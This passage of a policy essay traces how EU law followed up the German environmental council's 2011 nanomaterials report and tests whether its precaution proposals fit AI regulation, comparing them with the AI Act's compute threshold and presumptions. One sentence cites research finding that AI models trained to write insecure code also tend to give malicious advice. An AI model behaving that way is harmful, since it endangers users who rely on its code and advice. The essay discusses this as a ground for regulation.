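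The EU treated silver similarly. Its scientific committee on consumer safety lacked the data to establish that colloidal nanosilver was safe in cosmetics, but it found grounds for concern. A 2024 regulation banned the ingredient, and since February 2025 companies cannot place new cosmetics containing it on the market. This is close to action on an abstract concern, but the ban covers only cosmetics.

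For less strictly regulated products, the SRU proposed a general power to restrict them, require labels or demand approval on the basis of an abstract concern alone. Manufacturers would carry out a provisional risk assessment and, if the risk appeared high, a fuller one. Stricter liability would encourage them to comply. The Commission thought the general product safety directive and the EU's alert system for dangerous products were sufficient. The directive already required authorities to take account of the precautionary principle, as does the regulation that replaced it in December 2024, but neither creates the specific power the SRU wanted for nanoproducts.

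### Emissions, accidents and waste

The SRU proposed controls on companies that handle nanomaterials instead of general limit values, which the available data could not support. Plants would need a permit to handle nanomaterials that barely dissolve. If a material raised an abstract concern, operators would have to minimise emissions, and the rules on major accidents would apply. Production waste containing nanomaterials would count as hazardous until researchers knew more about it. The council also suggested examining whether companies should take back certain products after use.

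In 2012, the European Commission found that EU environmental law covered nanomaterials in principle but contained no special limits or waste categories for them. It did not introduce any, preferring to control nanomaterials earlier, through REACH and product law, because exposure data were lacking and escaped nanoparticles would be technically difficult to remove. Once a material had a hazard classification, many environmental rules would apply automatically.

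This works only if authorities can classify the material, and the results have been mixed. The evidence was strong enough for certain multi-walled carbon nanotubes. In 2022, ECHA's risk assessment committee supported a German proposal to classify them as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled. The proposal covered tubes at least 30 nanometres thick and 5 micrometres long. Thicker tubes tend to be stiffer, so the minimum thickness partly reflects stiffness, which the SRU's decision tree had left out.

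In 2020, the Commission classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens when inhaled, largely on the basis of a study in rats. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in November 2022 because ECHA's committee had used the density of individual particles to assess how overloaded the rats' lungs were. The particles in the study tended to clump together, and clumps are less dense, so the same weight takes up more space in the lungs. The committee could therefore have underestimated the overload. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025.

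The same substance is thus banned from food because EFSA could not confirm its safety, while the attempt to classify it as a carcinogen failed because the authorities had not assessed the evidence properly. The two cases do not contradict each other, since they concern different routes into the body, but they show how much the outcome depends on who has to resolve the doubt. Where environmental protection relies on classification, the authorities have to resolve it, as the SRU had complained.

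### One law for all nanomaterials

The SRU feared that changes scattered across many laws would be hard for the public to follow, so it proposed a single legal act that would amend the individual laws and begin with a general part. This part would define nanomaterials, make the precautionary principle binding, create the product register and contain the general power to act on an abstract concern. The SRU preferred a European act, but suggested a German one if the EU could not agree in the foreseeable future.

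The EU kept its sector-by-sector approach. The Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Nanomaterials*, an overview of current EU law, describes provisions spread across regulations and directives. Only the common definition resembles the general part that the SRU had in mind, but it is a recommendation and becomes binding only when a law adopts it.

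## Use as a model for AI and other technologies

The Sachverständigenrat für Umweltfragen (SRU) claimed at the end of its summary that the essential findings carry over to other technologies. It added that a democracy can keep its trust in technical progress only if new technologies are developed with precaution.

In an earlier paragraph, the council argued that some of its proposed changes could serve as a model for other substances and products, because the lack of precaution in the law was not limited to nanomaterials. That claim is narrower than the one about other technologies and better supported. The wider claim depends on the choice of example. The council picked nanotechnology because it combined difficulties typical of new technologies: great opportunities across many industries, risks that are hard to survey, rapid innovation, and existing rules that did not fit. AI presents the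 same difficulties, but it may need different remedies.

The council did not analyse in detail any nanotechnology that crosses into fields such as information technology and biotechnology, because it considered these emerging hybrids too unformed for a study of risks and precautions. The exclusion applied to hybrids rather than to computing or genetic engineering as such, so it does not contradict the claim that the findings carry over. But it means the council never tried its test on anything like software. The exclusion also fits poorly with the council's advice to act early, because a technology is usually still unformed when early action would help most.

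### Who has cited the report

The known citations come from nanomaterials policy. The Green group in the Bundestag used several of the report's proposals in a motion, and a background paper by the consultancy Ökopol on risk management has a section on the council's analysis of plant and environmental law. Neither document used the report as a model for a different technology.

Two later publications extend lessons from nanomaterials to other fields, but neither shows signs of having taken the idea from the SRU. Germany's Federal Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2022) noted that many of the issues raised by nanomaterials also apply to more complex advanced materials. It proposed a definition of "materials of concern" to identify those that need assessment. This resembles the SRU's ranking by level of concern, but "concern" is a common term in chemicals law, and the agency was building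 on earlier work and on discussions at events such as the environment ministry's NanoDialog. *Vorsorge für Innovation* (2023), from Austria's Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA), suggests examining whether Austria's own precautionary approach to nanomaterials, which includes an expert commission and an independent safety research programme, could work for other innovations.

A small search found no work on AI that cites the report. A web search for the German title together with AI terms returned 20 results, none of which looked like a work on AI. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), a critique of AI policy, does not include the report in its reference list. The chapters on precaution and human rights in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), which argue for a duty to regulate AI, do not mention it either. The search did not cover the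 English title, the abbreviation "SRU 2011", Calliess's name, the literature on genetic engineering or the bibliographies of German books on AI law, where a citation would be most likely.

If German AI lawyers reason much as the SRU did, they may have learned to do so from sources other than the report. *Digitales Risiko* (Klaus, 2025), a dissertation on risk-based regulation in EU digital law, discusses the classic three-level model of German safety law and the European precautionary principle, both of which are older than the report.

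### The legal case for precaution with AI

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has five steps:

1. Scientists disagree about whether AI threatens humanity at all. The precautionary principle is meant for serious or irreversible harms on which the science is unsettled, so disagreement does not excuse inaction.
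2. The principle applies outside environmental law. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology use it to protect health, and an EU court has extended it to health and consumer safety.
3. The principle can require action as well as permit it. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has held that states' duty of care applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
4. The right to life leads to the same duty, and human rights courts can enforce it. The European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect people from dangerous activities, such as the operation of a waste site or a reservoir near homes, even before the threat materialises.
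5. States must therefore assess the risks of AI and create rules for licensing, operating and supervising it.

The standard in the third step is close to the SRU's abstract concern, since both require plausible grounds but no proof. Druzin and colleagues are more optimistic about trade law than the SRU, which thought that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade required clear proof of danger. They cite a 2001 ruling on asbestos in which the WTO's appeal body allowed states to rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion when defending health measures under that agreement.

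The authors concede several weaknesses. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law, and some scholars still confine it to the environment. Human rights law binds states but not companies. The authors also leave open what form regulation should take.

A further problem with the fourth step is that experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction at all. Everyone accepts that a reservoir can flood the houses below it, so the uncertainty in such cases is about when and how badly. The authors rely partly on the number of leading researchers who are worried. That is a reason to investigate the question, but the SRU's test would also require examining the scientific grounds for their worry.

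### Critics of precaution

Early critics thought precaution would sacrifice too many of AI's benefits. In 2019 Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, warned that applying the precautionary principle to AI would limit innovation and discourage adoption, holding back growth and social progress. In 2022 the legal scholar John McGinnis argued that AI's benefits were certain while there was no consensus on its existential risks, and he wanted to postpone regulation until regulators knew more. Both texts predate the widespread use of chatbots. Druzin and colleagues, who quote them, reply that even Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, accepts precaution against possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

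McGinnis's advice to wait also depends on regulators still being able to act later. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as knowledge grows. Closing borders against an epidemic, for example, works best early, when the authorities still know little about the disease. This is a good argument against waiting when harms spread quickly or cannot be undone, but it is much weaker for harms like biased credit scoring, where regulators can collect evidence and order a correction.

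Oldenburg and Papyshev object to basing policy on speculation. They compared three manifestos on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen wants faster development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on present injustice. They found that each manifesto treats AI's future as largely fixed unless its own remedy is adopted. They want governments to record the harm AI actually does, test policies in pilot projects and revise them often. They do not reject precaution, but would treat worst cases as hypotheses to test.

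One text per camp is a thin basis for conclusions about policy, and the authors say they have not shown how such ideas reach policymakers. Their approach also works only if society survives its mistakes. They point to nuclear regulators, who improved their rules after accidents, but acknowledge that many people expect an AI catastrophe to be final. Their criticism of existing law is stronger. They argue that the EU's AI Act sorts systems into risk classes as if regulators could identify the risks in advance and those risks were the same in every setting. A similar objection applies to the SRU's decision tree.

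### How well the proposals fit AI

The SRU did not apply its proposals to AI, so the rest of this section is analysis. The closest legal counterpart is the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans some practices and sets companies' duties according to risk. The comparison uses the text adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, including a delay to the rules for high-risk systems.

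The trigger for state action, an abstract concern, transfers most easily because it is not specific to chemicals. Experimental results could be enough to establish such a concern about AI, though a thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paper clips probably would not be. Kolt and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems that misbehave in one way, such as writing insecure code, tend to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as giving malicious advice. This is a plausible reason to suspect those systems, but not all AI. The SRU made the same distinction when it opposed compulsory authorisation for every nanomaterial.

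The SRU's trigger would also improve on the AI Act in one respect. The Act defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. Kolt and colleagues criticise this definition because failures in connected systems can spread in unforeseen ways. Under the SRU's trigger, an authority would need plausible grounds for suspecting harm but would not have to predict its course. The trigger still could not cover harms that nobody has any scientific reason to expect, since the SRU ruled out precaution based on a mere hunch.

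The decision tree transfers much less well to AI. Its questions about solubility, persistence and barriers in the body come from toxicology, where researchers had at least a leading theory of how particles damage cells. AI has no comparable short list of properties that reliably predict harm. The rule that an unknown answer counts as a "yes" would also initially rank almost every new model as a high concern, because developers often do not know what a model can do until they have tested it. The ranking would then no longer help authorities set priorities.

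The questions about exposure are easier to adapt to AI. The SRU asked whether a nanomaterial was firmly embedded in a product. Kolt and colleagues similarly expect less severe risks from AI systems that operate in closed environments than from those connected to other systems. An authority could ask whether a system controls infrastructure or can act without human approval, and could often answer before understanding the model.

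### Who has to prove what

The AI Act already contains something like the SRU's rebuttable presumption of hazard. If the training of a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and classes it as a systemic risk. The developer can argue that the model poses no such risk despite its size, and the Commission decides. But the presumption depends on a threshold fixed in advance, whereas the SRU wanted the state to present indications of risk first. The consequences are also milder. A developer that fails to rebut the presumption can still sell its model, but must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack.

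Druzin and colleagues would go much further and have authorities withhold permission until developers fully understand the possible adverse effects of their products. The SRU rejected such a general reversal of the burden of proof and asked manufacturers only to make it reasonably probable that no harm would occur. The stricter rule would probably keep every advanced AI model off the market, since developers do not fully understand any of them. It also has little support in international law. In a 2010 judgment on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty that applied.

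The SRU put the burden on manufacturers partly because they know most about their products. This is less true of AI, because a model's new abilities can surprise its developer too. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics benchmark on which earlier models had solved 2 per cent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain too hard for AI for several years. Developers are still the best placed to provide evidence, because they control the training and can test a model before anyone else has access to it.

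### Tonnes and calculations

The computing threshold is similar to the tonnage thresholds in REACH, since both use an easily measured quantity to decide who has to supply safety information. But tonnage is a rough guide to how much of a substance people might encounter, while computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer can estimate the computing power before training starts, which gives authorities an early warning.

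Both measures can miss small but potent things, which is why the SRU wanted lower tonnage thresholds for nanomaterials. In AI, more efficient methods can give a model the same abilities with less training. Kolt and colleagues also describe reasoning models that gain new abilities by using more computing power when they answer a question, which a training threshold does not count. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Oldenburg and Papyshev similarly objected that such thresholds equate computing power with danger and neglect how people use the systems.

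A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. According to Kolt and colleagues, the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year on average between 2010 and 2024. At that rate, a developer whose largest model used a tenth of the threshold will cross it in about a year and a half. The number of regulated models could therefore grow quickly while some capable smaller ones remain unregulated. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission adjust the threshold and designate models below it. The SRU proposed requiring basic data for any amount of a nanomaterial, which suggests a short set of tests for smaller models too.

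### Registers, approvals and copies

The product register is easier to apply to AI, because authorities can trace a product without knowing exactly how it causes harm. Many companies build products on the same few models, so a defect in one model can appear in all the products built on it. The AI Act sets up an EU database for high-risk systems, but not for every product that uses a particular model. A register modelled on the SRU's would record which model each commercial product contains, so authorities could warn the affected companies when someone finds a fault. It would not cover people who download a model and run it privately.

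Provisional approval would be a bigger change. AI has the same shortage of mature tests as nanomaterials had in 2011, but most AI systems don't need approval in the first place. Klaus describes the EU's rules on data protection, AI and online platforms, taken together, as a rejection of prior approval by authorities. Lawmakers would first have to create an approval system, at least for the models that cause the most concern.

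Such a system would have to handle products that change. A nanomaterial can lose its coating or form clumps, and an AI model can gain abilities after release when its developer updates it or a customer connects it to new tools. The SRU's duty to review decisions was mainly a response to growing knowledge about a material. For AI, authorities would also need to repeat tests whenever the model or its use changed substantially. If they treated every modified model as a new variant, as the SRU's decision tree does with coatings, they would soon have a backlog like the one in nanotoxicology. Kolt and colleagues think that automated testing may become necessary for this reason, despite its shortcomings.

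The law may also fall behind the technology. Klaus writes that the mass spread of chatbots was apparently not foreseeable when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators added the chapter on general-purpose models only in the final talks between the EU institutions, and he thinks the Act would otherwise have been outdated when it entered into force.

Provisional approval is useful only if an authority can withdraw it. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off. Once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can keep and run a copy. Withdrawing approval could then stop companies from selling the model but not remove the copies. An authority applying the SRU's approach to AI would therefore have to demand stronger evidence from a developer before it publishes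 the weights than before it offers the model as an online service.
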